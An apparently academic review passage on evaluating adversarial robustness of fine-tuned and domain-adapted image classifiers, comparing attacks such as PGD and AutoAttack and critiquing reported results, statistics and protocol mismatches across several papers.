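The evaluator could also run the guided attack of Naseer and colleagues with the undefended DANN as the surrogate. PGD already reduces that model's accuracy almost to zero, which shows that its gradients are useful. Starting PGD from images that fooled another defence would take even less computation.

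## Testing fine-tuned models

A developer who has labels for the new images can fine-tune a pre-trained model on them without domain adaptation. Adversarial training is then straightforward because both the attack and the weight update can use true labels. The evaluator can also hold out some labelled images for testing, whereas UDA studies often test on the images used for adaptation.

A fine-tuned model's robustness can come from adversarial training before fine-tuning (as in the robust pre-training of Awais and colleagues), during fine-tuning, or both. It also depends on which weights the developer allows to change.

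### Four ways to fine-tune

In June 2025, Zhao and Bagchi compared four fine-tuning methods, each of which also trains a new final layer for the new categories:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network.
- Linear probing trains only the final layer and leaves the features fixed.
- BitFit also trains the biases, the constants that layers add to their outputs.
- Adapters are small extra layers placed inside the network. Training changes them but not the original weights.

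The starting points were two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, both adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 4/255. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin at 4/255 and 8/255 and ViT at 8/255, on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers102, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They generated the training images either with plain FGSM or with seven steps of PGD of size ε/4. These are Swin's accuracies in per cent under PGD-10 at 8/255, with the PGD-trained model before the slash and the FGSM-trained model after it:

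| Fine-tuning | Caltech256 | Dogs | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50.2 / 50.1 | 24.5 / 23.8 | 48.4 / 47.4 | 60.1 / 57.6 | 36.2 / 35.7 |
| Linear probing | 53.4 / 52.2 | 34.2 / 33.4 | 41.6 / 40.4 | 35.2 / 32.5 | 24.8 / 23.4 |
| BitFit | 57.4 / 55.5 | 37.2 / 35.9 | 49.7 / 48.8 | 52.7 / 52.3 | 35.3 / 33.0 |
| Adapters | 57.8 / 56.9 | 36.8 / 35.0 | 49.9 / 48.7 | 58.9 / 56.2 | 36.9 / 34.6 |

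With PGD training, linear probing is 25 points less robust than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but 10 points more robust on Stanford Dogs, probably because Stanford Dogs resembles ImageNet more closely. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the pre-trained features already suit them, and full fine-tuning may damage those features. CIFAR-10's tiny images look quite different from ImageNet's, even after enlargement. The overlap with ImageNet also makes the Stanford Dogs result less reliable, because the network may have seen some of the test photographs during pre-training.

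Full fine-tuning also depends heavily on how the final layer is initialized. On Dogs at 4/255, it reached 39.3% accuracy under PGD-10 with the usual random final layer. It reached 64.6% when Zhao and Bagchi first trained that layer by adversarial linear probing, a method called RoLI. They also lowered the initial learning rate for full fine-tuning from their default of 0.05 to 0.005, so some of the gain may come from smaller weight changes.

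### FGSM or PGD for the training images

FGSM training was almost as good as PGD training at these budgets. Swin models trained with FGSM had lower robust accuracy under PGD-10 than those trained with PGD, on average by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, but their clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher. For ViT, robust accuracy was 1.85 points lower with FGSM training at 8/255.

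FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training, because each step needs one pass through the network for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with seven and one for PGD. Updating fewer weights saves much less time, because the attack still has to backpropagate through the whole network. With PGD training on Caltech256, linear probing took 719 minutes and full fine-tuning took 810.

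Zhao and Bagchi report each model at the epoch where its PGD-10 accuracy on the test images was highest. Because they chose the epoch using the test images, the scores are somewhat optimistic. With labelled data, it is easy to choose the epoch on a separate validation set instead.

### From PGD-10 to AutoAttack

Zhao and Bagchi also ran the full AutoAttack on 1,000 random test images each from Dogs and Flowers. The scores appear to be for Swin, the only network with results at both budgets. These are the accuracies of the PGD-trained models at 4/255, in per cent:

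| Fine-tuning | Dogs, PGD-10 | Dogs, AutoAttack | Flowers, PGD-10 | Flowers, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39.3 | 32.4 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Linear probing | 69.0 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 49.3 |
| BitFit | 66.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 | 63.4 |
| Adapters | 67.3 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 57.0 |

They describe the trends as similar to those under PGD-10. This holds for the comparison between FGSM and PGD training, where the average gap under AutoAttack was at most 0.5 points, but not for the comparison between fine-tuning methods. Linear probing loses 16 points on Dogs and 13 on Flowers, more than any other method, and drops from first place to third on Dogs. At 8/255 it again loses the most on both datasets, though only 8 to 9 points.

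Sampling error cannot explain accuracy drops this large, since the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. PGD-10 must have missed many adversarial examples. Without its step size or the results for each AutoAttack component, we cannot tell whether it missed them because the search was too short or because it used the cross-entropy loss.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy on FGSM images keeps rising. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) reports an example in a small ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, using FGSM from a random start and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a step size equal to the budget, the model had 56.9% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD. With a step 1.25 times as large,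 its clean accuracy was 49.3% and its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

Golgooni and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy under PGD to FGSM's use of only the sign of the gradient. If a small weight update moves one entry of the gradient from 0.001 to −0.001, the change to that pixel value jumps from +8 to −8. Late in training many entries are close to zero, so the training images can change abruptly, and the next weight update is then very large. On CIFAR-10, the weights jumped in the same epoch in which accuracy under PGD collapsed, though the timing doesn't show which caused which. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence, because ignoring the smallest 45% of gradient entries prevented the collapse and gave 25.1% accuracy under PGD.

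Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin on Caltech256 at increasing budgets to look for catastrophic overfitting. The last two columns show peak percentage accuracy under PGD-10 at 16/255.

| Fine-tuning | Lowest budget with catastrophic overfitting | PGD-trained | FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12/255 | 34.45 | 24.45 |
| Adapters | 16/255 | 37.14 | 26.87 |
| BitFit | 24/255 | 35.36 | 24.14 |
| Linear probing | None up to 32/255 | 31.07 | 27.23 |

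They suggest that training fewer weights protects the model by limiting how far its features can change. But avoiding catastrophic overfitting does not make FGSM training as good as PGD training, because FGSM produces weaker training images at large budgets. BitFit did not collapse at 16/255, yet its FGSM-trained model was 11 points less robust than its PGD-trained one, a slightly larger gap than for the two methods that did collapse.

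Peak accuracy can also hide overfitting. At 12/255, the fully fine-tuned FGSM model began to overfit during training, but its peak accuracy of 37.7% was only 3.2 points below that of the PGD-trained model. The weights from the last epoch could be far less robust, so the evaluator should test the exact weights that the developer intends to use.

For comparison, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 on Caltech256 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD-10 ended near zero. This suggests that pre-training makes FGSM training more stable, although the architecture also differs. Both transformers had robust pre-training, so the study does not show whether FGSM fine-tuning is equally stable when it starts from ordinary weights.

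### Suboptimal transfer and Epsilon-Scheduling

Most publicly available pre-trained models have had no adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six of them, including Swin, ViT, ResNet-50 and two CLIP models, on Caltech256 and on image collections of dogs, birds, cars and aircraft. They updated all the weights for 50 epochs and generated the training images with seven steps of APGD.

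With a constant training budget, the models often had much lower clean accuracy than after ordinary fine-tuning, a result Ngnawé and colleagues call suboptimal transfer. In their tests with Swin and ViT, even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. Some models learned almost nothing; Swin, for example, classified only 7.7% of clean aircraft images correctly after training at 4/255.

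A delay in learning may explain this. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but at 4/255 it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays were strongly correlated with lower final accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the delay caused it.

Epsilon-Scheduling lets the model learn the new task before it has to resist attacks. For a target budget $\varepsilon_g$, the training budget at epoch $t$ is

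$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Ngnawé and colleagues set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. With a target budget of 4/255, the model trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, at 1.6/255 at epoch 22, and at the full 4/255 from epoch 37.

They compared the schedule with a constant budget on all 30 combinations of model and dataset. The schedule raised clean accuracy in every case at both 4/255 and 8/255, and it raised robust accuracy in 21 cases at 4/255 and 27 at 8/255. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the constant budget and reused them for the schedule, so the comparison should, if anything, favour the constant budget. Individual scores are less certain, because two of their tables give different clean accuracies for Swin on Cars at a constant 8/255. One gives 13.2%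 and the other 6.5%, but both are far below the 78.0% reached with the schedule.

They also ran the comparison on adversarially pre-trained models, which helps to separate the two sources of robustness. These are Swin's results on Aircraft at 4/255, in per cent:

| Pre-training | Budget during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Constant | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Natural | Scheduled | 73.8 | 32.0 |
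| Adversarial | Constant | 74.0 | 56.5 |
| Adversarial | Scheduled | 77.2 | 49.9 |

With the schedule, the naturally pre-trained model almost matches the clean accuracy of the adversarially pre-trained model with a constant budget, but its robust accuracy is 24.5 points lower. When the starting weights are robust, the schedule lowers robust accuracy by 6.6 points. A study that compared two fine-tuning methods from different starting weights could therefore easily attribute robustness from pre-training to the fine-tuning method.

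These robust accuracies come from ten steps of APGD with cross-entropy. Ngnawé and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on naturally pre-trained Swin for Aircraft and Cars. Robust accuracy was lower than under APGD by 0.6 to 1.2 points with the schedule and by 0.8 to 2.0 points with a constant budget. APGD was therefore a good approximation for Swin, but they did not check the other five models this way. AutoAttack took at least four hours per model, while APGD took five minutes or less.

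### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a single score for the whole accuracy curve from zero to the target budget. Expected robustness is the average robust accuracy over that range:

$$\mathrm{ER}(\varepsilon_g)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

This is the accuracy to expect if the attacker's budget is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. In practice, they measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, this gives

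$$\mathrm{ER}\big(\tfrac{4}{255}\big)\approx\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=0}^{3}\frac{\mathrm{RA}\big(\tfrac{i}{255}\big)+\mathrm{RA}\big(\tfrac{i+1}{255}\big)}{2}$$

Models A and B, whose accuracy curves crossed in the earlier example, show how the score works. At budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, model A has accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90%, 70% and 40%. The averages of neighbouring values are 90%, 90%, 80% and 55%, and their mean, 78.75%, is the model's expected robustness. Model B has accuracies of 70%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 50%, which give an expected robustness of 65%. Model A scores much higher, although model B is more robust at the full budget of 4.

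Expected robustness is useful when the size of the attack varies, which Ngnawé and colleagues consider more realistic than assuming that every attack uses the full budget. However, an attacker who can change pixels by 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255, so only accuracy at the full budget matters against them. Expected robustness can also rise while worst-case robustness falls. For ViT on Dogs at 4/255, the schedule raised expected robustness from 36.9% to 41.6% but lowered robust accuracy from 20.0% to 15.7%. Evaluators should therefore report clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the target budget alongside expected robustness.

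### Fine-tuned vision-language models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a mug" and chooses the category whose sentence is most similar. It can therefore classify images from a new dataset without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Developers usually make CLIP more robust by adversarially fine-tuning the image encoder on ImageNet, and evaluators then test it on other datasets. The attacker needs only the list of categories and the true label to compute a cross-entropy loss from the similarities.

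Two evaluations from 2026 tested several such methods on the same CLIP architecture, ViT-B/32, at 1/255. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, introduced AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes on web images and their captions instead of ImageNet. They ran PGD-10 and AutoAttack on 14 datasets. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, used the original CLIP's predictions as soft labels for fine-tuning. They tested on 15 datasets, including ImageNet itself, using 20 PGD steps of size 1/255. The attack they call AutoAttack contains only two versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss. The table shows average accuracies in per cent and uses the strongest version of AdvFLYP.

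| Method | PGD-10, Xing and colleagues | AutoAttack, Xing and colleagues | PGD-20, Cui and colleagues | Two APGD attacks, Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 33.77 | 32.17 | 38.51 | 37.01 |
| PMG-AFT | 35.85 | 33.89 | 41.66 | 40.09 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.93 | 0.07 | 40.84 | 39.90 |
| AdvFLYP | 39.15 | 37.74 | – | – |
| AGFT | – | – | 46.57 | 42.81 |

Most methods lose one or two points when the attack becomes stronger. AGFT loses 3.8, which shrinks its lead over PMG-AFT from 4.9 points to 2.7. Cui and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM. Its averages were within 0.04 points of PGD's for all four of their fine-tuned models, so it gave no further information about AGFT's larger loss.

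A small loss in percentage points can be a large share of a model's remaining accuracy. When Xing and colleagues tested at 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy was 4.40% under PGD-10 and 2.49% under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 overstated it by more than 75%.

TGA-ZSR has the second-highest PGD-10 accuracy in Xing and colleagues' comparison, but its accuracy falls to 0.07% under AutoAttack, about the same as CLIP without any defence (0.05%). Cui and colleagues' two APGD attacks lowered its accuracy by less than one point. Gradient masking could explain the difference if only the targeted DLR attack, FAB or Square can overcome it, since Cui and colleagues ran none of these. The two groups also trained their own versions of TGA-ZSR, so the models may differ. One evaluation may also contain a mistake, such as running AutoAttack on the wrong weights.

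Running each AutoAttack component separately on both sets of weights would narrow down the possible causes. Reclassifying the saved adversarial images with the intended model would show whether the weights were mixed up.

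## Comparing methods under one protocol

The attack, the budget and the number of steps can each change robust accuracy by more than the gap between two competing defences. The ranking in a table that mixes results from different tests may therefore reflect differences between the tests rather than between the defences. A large comparison that Huang and colleagues published in November 2025 has this problem, and earlier papers contain enough overlapping measurements to check it.

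### RFA's figures from another test

The main tables compare the DART of Huang and colleagues with several earlier defences. They list RFA at 84.2% clean and 74.3% robust accuracy on Office-31, and at 72.9% and 47.7% on VisDA-2017. Awais and colleagues published the same figures, to one decimal place, in 2021. They used 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 3, a ResNet-50 and the UDA algorithm MDD. Huang and colleagues, however, tested DART and its baselines with a limit of 0.1 and 40 steps of size 0.05, and used the larger ResNet-101 on VisDA.

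They raised the limit to 0.1 to strengthen the attack. This allows pixel changes of 25.5/255, or about 5.7/255 if the limit applies after normalisation. RFA most likely faced a limit of only 3/255, so its robust accuracy should look better by comparison. In the VisDA table, however, RFA scores below undefended CDAN, which has 48.6% robust accuracy. Awais and colleagues had also attacked undefended CDAN on VisDA, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

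The rows are even harder to compare because they use different networks and UDA algorithms. In the VisDA experiments of Awais and colleagues, RFA's robust accuracy was 36.5% with a ResNet-18 and 50.5% with a wide ResNet-50. With the ordinary ResNet-50, it ranged from 21.6% when the UDA algorithm was DAN to 47.7% when it was MDD.

### Undefended models as a common reference

An undefended network should keep almost no accuracy under a working white-box attack at these budgets. Its score is therefore a quick way to tell whether two papers' attacks are similarly strong. These are robust accuracies of undefended models, in per cent:

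| Benchmark | Awais and colleagues: CDAN, PGD-20, budget 3 | Wang and colleagues: DANN, AutoAttack, 2/255 | Huang and colleagues: CDAN, I-FGSM, limit 0.1 | Huang and colleagues: CDAN, AutoAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.0 | – | 34.7 | 12.5 |
| Office-Home | 0.0 | 0.4 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| VisDA-2017 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.6 | – |

A larger budget cannot raise a model's true robust accuracy, but here the accuracies are highest in the tests with the largest stated budget. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain this, because the two CDAN networks on Office-31 have similar clean accuracies (86.9% and 88.2%) and neither was adversarially trained. Huang and colleagues' I-FGSM attack must have missed many damaging changes.

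Their AutoAttack results suggest that the fault lies outside the I-FGSM search. On Office-Home, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.4% with a smaller perturbation budget. The stated budget for AutoAttack was almost three times as large as theirs, and the ratio is larger still if the limit applies to ordinary pixel values. AutoAttack sets its step sizes automatically and includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so a poor step size or masked gradients can hardly be responsible. The cause is more likely something all the attacks shared, such as the scale of the perturbation, the network that supplied the gradients, or the mode of its batch normalisation layers.

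### Office-31 under three attacks

Huang and colleagues also tested four versions of CDAN on Office-31 with I-FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. "AT" and "TRADES" are their own combinations of adversarial training with domain adaptation. The figures are percentages averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Clean | I-FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 12.5 |
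| AT | 69.9 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 25.8 |
| TRADES | 78.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 32.8 |
| DART of Huang and colleagues | 88.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 |

They read the table as evidence that DART generalises well to different attacks, because it keeps its accuracy under AutoAttack while the other three lose much of theirs. That describes the figures fairly, but it is good evidence of DART's robustness only if the attacks were strong, and several of the other results suggest they were not.

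AutoAttack lowers the AT model's accuracy 40.5 points further than PGD does. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that accuracy under AutoAttack was only about three points below the published result. PGD is also 7.2 points weaker than I-FGSM on the AT model. The two attacks normally differ only in PGD's random start, which should matter little over 40 steps, each half the perturbation budget.

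The results for single tasks are odder. On DSLR to Amazon, the AT model's accuracy is 35.8% on clean images, 41.3% under I-FGSM and 47.9% under PGD. Amazon has 2,817 images, so the model classified about 340 more of them correctly under PGD than without an attack. An attack that uses the true labels should rarely raise accuracy, either here or in the similar results on Office-Home. The perturbations seem to have acted more like noise, and a network trained on many perturbed images might well classify noisy images better than clean ones.

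PGD and AutoAttack also rank the tasks in nearly opposite orders. On Webcam to DSLR, the AT model has its highest accuracy under PGD (94.6%) and its lowest under AutoAttack (11.8%). On DSLR to Amazon, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 34.7%, only 1.1 points below its clean accuracy. This pattern seems more likely to come from an error in the code than from a property of the model.

AutoAttack lowers DART's accuracy by only 3.1 points on Office-31, but by much more on DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in 345 categories. When Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 DomainNet tasks, DART's average accuracy fell from 38.1% to 18.0%. The average for SRoUDA, an earlier defence, fell from 29.7% to 18.8%, leaving it slightly ahead. On the Sketch to Real task, DART has 52.0% clean accuracy, 48.7% under I-FGSM and 14.6% under AutoAttack. Testing with I-FGSM therefore overstated DART's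 robustness on that task by at least 34 points, and the claim of good generalisation across attacks does not hold for DomainNet.

### What a rerun would settle

A rerun should begin with the undefended CDAN. The evaluator would put it in inference mode, apply a budget of 3/255 to pixels before normalisation, and run 20 steps of PGD with the true labels. If accuracy falls close to zero, as it did for Awais and colleagues, the original attack was at fault and the evaluator can use the new one on the defended models. If the model still classifies about a third of the images correctly, as before, the evaluator has to find the error before testing anything else.

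The next step is to attack DART using gradients from its own weights. If the original test used the frozen UDA model's gradients instead, DART's accuracy should fall sharply. This would not explain the result for the undefended CDAN, because there the frozen model and the tested model would be the same network. One explanation that would cover all the rows is that every model received images computed on some other network. Saving the attacked images and measuring the largest pixel change would also show whether the real perturbation was much smaller than the stated 0.1.

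The last step is to run RFA and DART with the same network, the same UDA algorithm and the same attacks. Huang and colleagues tested RFA with AutoAttack on Office-31, where it kept 55.0% accuracy, but that model's clean accuracy was only 78.9%, 5.3 points below the published RFA. DART might still perform much better, but we can't tell from the present figures because nobody knows what perturbations the models withstood.

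### ARTUDA and RFA at 20 steps

Lo and Patel handled the same problem more carefully, increasing the attack steps from three to 20 to match the published tests of RFA and robust pre-training. The comparison covers three UDA algorithms on VisDA. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-20, in per cent.

| UDA algorithm | Undefended | Robust pre-training | RFA | ARTUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
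| DANN | 73.2 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 38.2 | 65.3 / 34.1 | 65.5 / 40.7 |
| JAN | 64.2 / 0.0 | 55.1 / 32.2 | 63.0 / 32.8 | 58.5 / 34.4 |
| CDAN | 75.1 / 0.0 | 68.0 / 41.7 | 72.0 / 43.5 | 68.0 / 43.6 |

The undefended models do match here. Lo and Patel trained their own, and their clean accuracies are within two points of those Awais and colleagues reported for the same algorithms. Both groups measured 0% accuracy under attack. They also used the same network and took their training settings from the same software library, so the defended models are reasonably comparable too, although neither group gives the step size of its attack.

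ARTUDA has the highest robust accuracy with all three algorithms, and Lo and Patel conclude that it outperforms both older methods. With CDAN, however, it leads RFA by only 0.1 points, or about 55 of 55,400 images, and RFA has 4.0 points more clean accuracy, so most users would probably prefer RFA there. The comparison also leaves out MDD, the algorithm with which RFA did best. With MDD, RFA has 72.9% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy, both higher than ARTUDA's best results in the table.

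RFA relies on several adversarially trained ImageNet models. If nobody has published suitable ones, training them takes a lot of compute. ARTUDA needs no such models, but it must generate attacks throughout adaptation. Starting ARTUDA from the same robust weights as RFA would separate the benefit of the training method from that of the weights.

### DomainRobust and the DART of Wang and colleagues

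Wang and colleagues trained every method themselves instead of copying published results. Their testbed, DomainRobust, covers 46 pairs of source and target domains from four collections: digits, Office-Home, VisDA and PACS. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories. They compared 11 training methods and trained 29,700 models in all.

All methods use a ResNet-50 with frozen batch normalisation layers on every collection except the digits. Each method starts from the same naturally trained DANN and trains for the same number of iterations with the same data augmentation. Training attacks take five PGD steps of 1/255 within a budget of 2/255. Wang and colleagues test with 20-step PGD and the full AutoAttack at the same budget, and also run experiments at 8/255. The test images are a fifth of the target domain (a tenth for VisDA), held out during adaptation.

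Their own method, also called DART, trains a feature extractor $g$ and a classifier $f$ on the objective

$$\min_{g,f}\; L(f\circ g;\, x_s, y_s)+\max_{\|\tilde{x}_t-x_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\lambda_1\,\Omega(x_s,\tilde{x}_t)+\lambda_2\,L(f\circ g;\,\tilde{x}_t,\hat{y}_t)\Big]$$

where $\Omega$ measures how far apart the features of the two domains are, $\hat{y}_t$ are pseudo-labels, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The attack on the target images increases the classification loss and also tries to move the images away from the source domain. ARTUDA's attack ignores the distance between domains. The source images $x_s$ can be clean or attacked, and Wang and colleagues tried both.

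The main results below show clean accuracy before the slash and accuracy under AutoAttack after it, in per cent. "Pseudo-label" means the method trains on target images with fixed labels from a DANN.

| Training | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DANN | 69.9 / 53.4 | 57.4 / 0.4 | 81.1 / 3.6 | 73.0 / 0.0 |
| PGD-AT, source only | 71.5 / 61.7 | 49.7 / 29.9 | 65.7 / 47.0 | 36.2 / 28.5 |
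| PGD-AT, pseudo-label | 73.8 / 68.6 | 52.7 / 39.8 | 82.0 / 69.6 | 77.7 / 69.6 |
| TRADES, pseudo-label | 73.9 / 69.4 | 53.0 / 40.6 | 82.7 / 71.1 | 76.6 / 69.1 |
| ARTUDA | 74.3 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 37.1 | 74.6 / 58.1 | 58.9 / 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 73.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 38.7 | 76.1 / 64.0 | 64.7 / 51.2 |
| DART of Wang and colleagues, clean source | 78.3 / 74.4 | 56.4 / 39.6 | 85.5 / 72.6 | 78.4 / 71.3 |
| The same, attacked source | 77.8 / 73.9 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 84.4 / 72.2 | 77.6 / 70.6 |

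Wang and colleagues emphasise that DART beats ARTUDA and SRoUDA on all four collections, with leads of 25 and 20 points on VisDA under AutoAttack. But the two pseudo-label baselines, which earlier work on robust UDA had not tested, also beat ARTUDA and SRoUDA on every collection except the digits. DART leads the better of these baselines by 5.0 points on the digits, 1.7 on VisDA, 1.5 on PACS and 1.0 on Office-Home. On Office-Home, the version of DART with clean source images is less robust than pseudo-label TRADES.

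The pseudo-label results also contradict Lo and Patel, whose pseudo-label model had only 33.1% clean accuracy on VisDA. Unlike Lo and Patel, Wang and colleagues average both directions of adaptation, freeze the batch normalisation layers, and use labelled target images to choose the DANN that supplies the pseudo-labels. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy. The results show that pseudo-labels do not always fail as they did in Lo and Patel's test.

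### Model selection with target labels

For each method and task, Wang and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings (ten on VisDA) and kept the model that did best on a labelled validation set from the target domain. A UDA user would not normally have such a set, and Wang and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound when labels are unavailable. All the methods get the same help, so the comparison is still fairer than one where each research group selects its models differently.

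DART uses the validation labels more than the baselines do, because it replaces the network that supplies its pseudo-labels whenever the model in training scores better on the validation set. When adapting from SVHN (house-number digits) to MNIST (handwritten digits), DART scored 98.2% under AutoAttack with this updating and 85.1% with fixed pseudo-labels. On Photo to Sketch, it scored 79.5% with updating and 75.4% without. Some of DART's advantage over the pseudo-label baselines may therefore depend on having labelled target images. Evaluators could test this by repeating the experiment with a selection rule that needs no target labels.

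The ranking of the methods can also depend on the UDA algorithm. On Photo to Sketch, Wang and colleagues replaced DANN's domain classifier with one of two statistical distances, MMD or CORAL. ARTUDA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.2% with DANN, 52.8% with MMD and 31.6% with CORAL. A simpler method, which trains on attacked source images and clean target images, was less robust than ARTUDA with DANN (60.9%) but more robust with MMD (65.7%) and CORAL (53.8%).

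### SRoUDA's settings in two comparisons

SRoUDA alternates between adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images and fine-tuning the network that produces the labels. It also introduces new data augmentation, including random masking. In DomainRobust, Wang and colleagues applied the same augmentation scheme to every method, which isolates the effect of the training procedure but tests SRoUDA without its own augmentation. That augmentation might improve SRoUDA's results, and it might also improve those of the other methods. Running each method with both augmentation schemes would test both possibilities.

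For SRoUDA on Office-31, Huang and colleagues report 87.3% clean and 75.8% robust accuracy in their main table, but 83.2% and 75.4% in their AutoAttack table. The clean accuracies differ, so the results come from different models, and the 0.4-point gap in robust accuracy does not show that AutoAttack was only slightly stronger than the other attack. They do not say which of their figures for earlier defences come from new runs.

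The AutoAttack table for Office-Home also contains an arithmetic error. It gives SRoUDA's averages as 60.1% clean and 54.7% robust accuracy, which are exactly its results on the single task Clipart to Art. Its averages over all twelve tasks are 66.8% and 61.3%. With the correct figures, Huang and colleagues' DART leads SRoUDA by 2.1 points in robust accuracy instead of 8.7, and SRoUDA has slightly higher clean accuracy.

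Their VisDA table probably has a copying error too. The clean and attacked accuracies for CDAN with DART in the last six categories are identical to those for MDD with DART in the first six. As a result, the table gives CDAN with DART 97.9% clean accuracy on trucks, compared with 36.4% for undefended CDAN. The printed averages do not match the category accuracies, so they may have been computed from the correct data. Recomputing the averages in a results table takes a few minutes and can change its conclusion.

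### The per-image worst case over several attacks

When an evaluator has run several attacks within the same budget, the best estimate of robust accuracy is the share of images that survive all of them. With $\delta_i^{(a)}$ for the change that attack $a$ makes to image $i$, and $a=0$ for the clean image, this is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{joint}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{a=0}^{A}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(x_i+\delta_i^{(a)}\big)=y_i\right]$$

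The product is one only if the model is right about the image every time.

Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly. FGSM fools it on images 1 to 3, PGD on images 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and MI-FGSM on images 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
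| PGD | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| MI-FGSM | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

The model's lowest accuracy under any single attack is 50%, but it classifies only three images correctly under all three attacks. FGSM is the weakest attack, yet including it lowers the joint accuracy by ten points because it is the only one that fools the model on image 3.

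Joint accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack, cannot be calculated from its accuracy under each attack alone. On VisDA, ARTUDA has 65.5% clean accuracy, 44.3% under PGD and 45.0% under MI-FGSM. Assuming that every image it classifies correctly under attack is also classified correctly without one, its joint accuracy under the two attacks could be anywhere from 23.8% to 44.3%. If evaluators publish the result for each image, other researchers can add their own attacks to the same table.

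Even AutoAttack, which combines four attacks in this way, can fail on images where plain PGD succeeds. A third version of Wang and colleagues' DART has 71.3% accuracy on VisDA under PGD and 71.9% under AutoAttack. If this is not a misprint, the joint accuracy under both attacks is at most 71.3%.

### Sampling error and repeated training

Test images are a sample of the images a model might receive, so a measured accuracy has a standard error of about

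$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

for accuracy $p$ on $n$ images. With 41% accuracy on the 4,365 Clipart images in Office-Home, it is 0.7 points, which gives a 95% range of about 1.5 points either way. At the same accuracy, the error is 0.2 points on VisDA's 55,388 COCO photographs and 2.2 points on the 498 DSLR images in Office-31.

Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. On Art to Clipart under PGD, TRADES leads ARTUDA by 0.3 points, or 13 images. If the two models disagree on 400 images, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{400}=20$ images, so a lead of 13 could easily be chance. Under MI-FGSM, TRADES leads by about 74 images. With the same number of disagreements, that would be 3.7 standard errors, too many to explain by chance in the choice of test images.

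Chance in training could still explain small differences between methods. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment three times, and ARTUDA's average under AutoAttack on VisDA has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a single run typically differs from the average by about 2.6 points. Each run also used new hyperparameters and a new split of the data, so retraining with the same settings would probably vary less. Even so, ARTUDA's 2.5-point lead over robust pre-training in Lo and Patel's DANN comparison is too small to rely on without repeated runs.

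### A matched protocol

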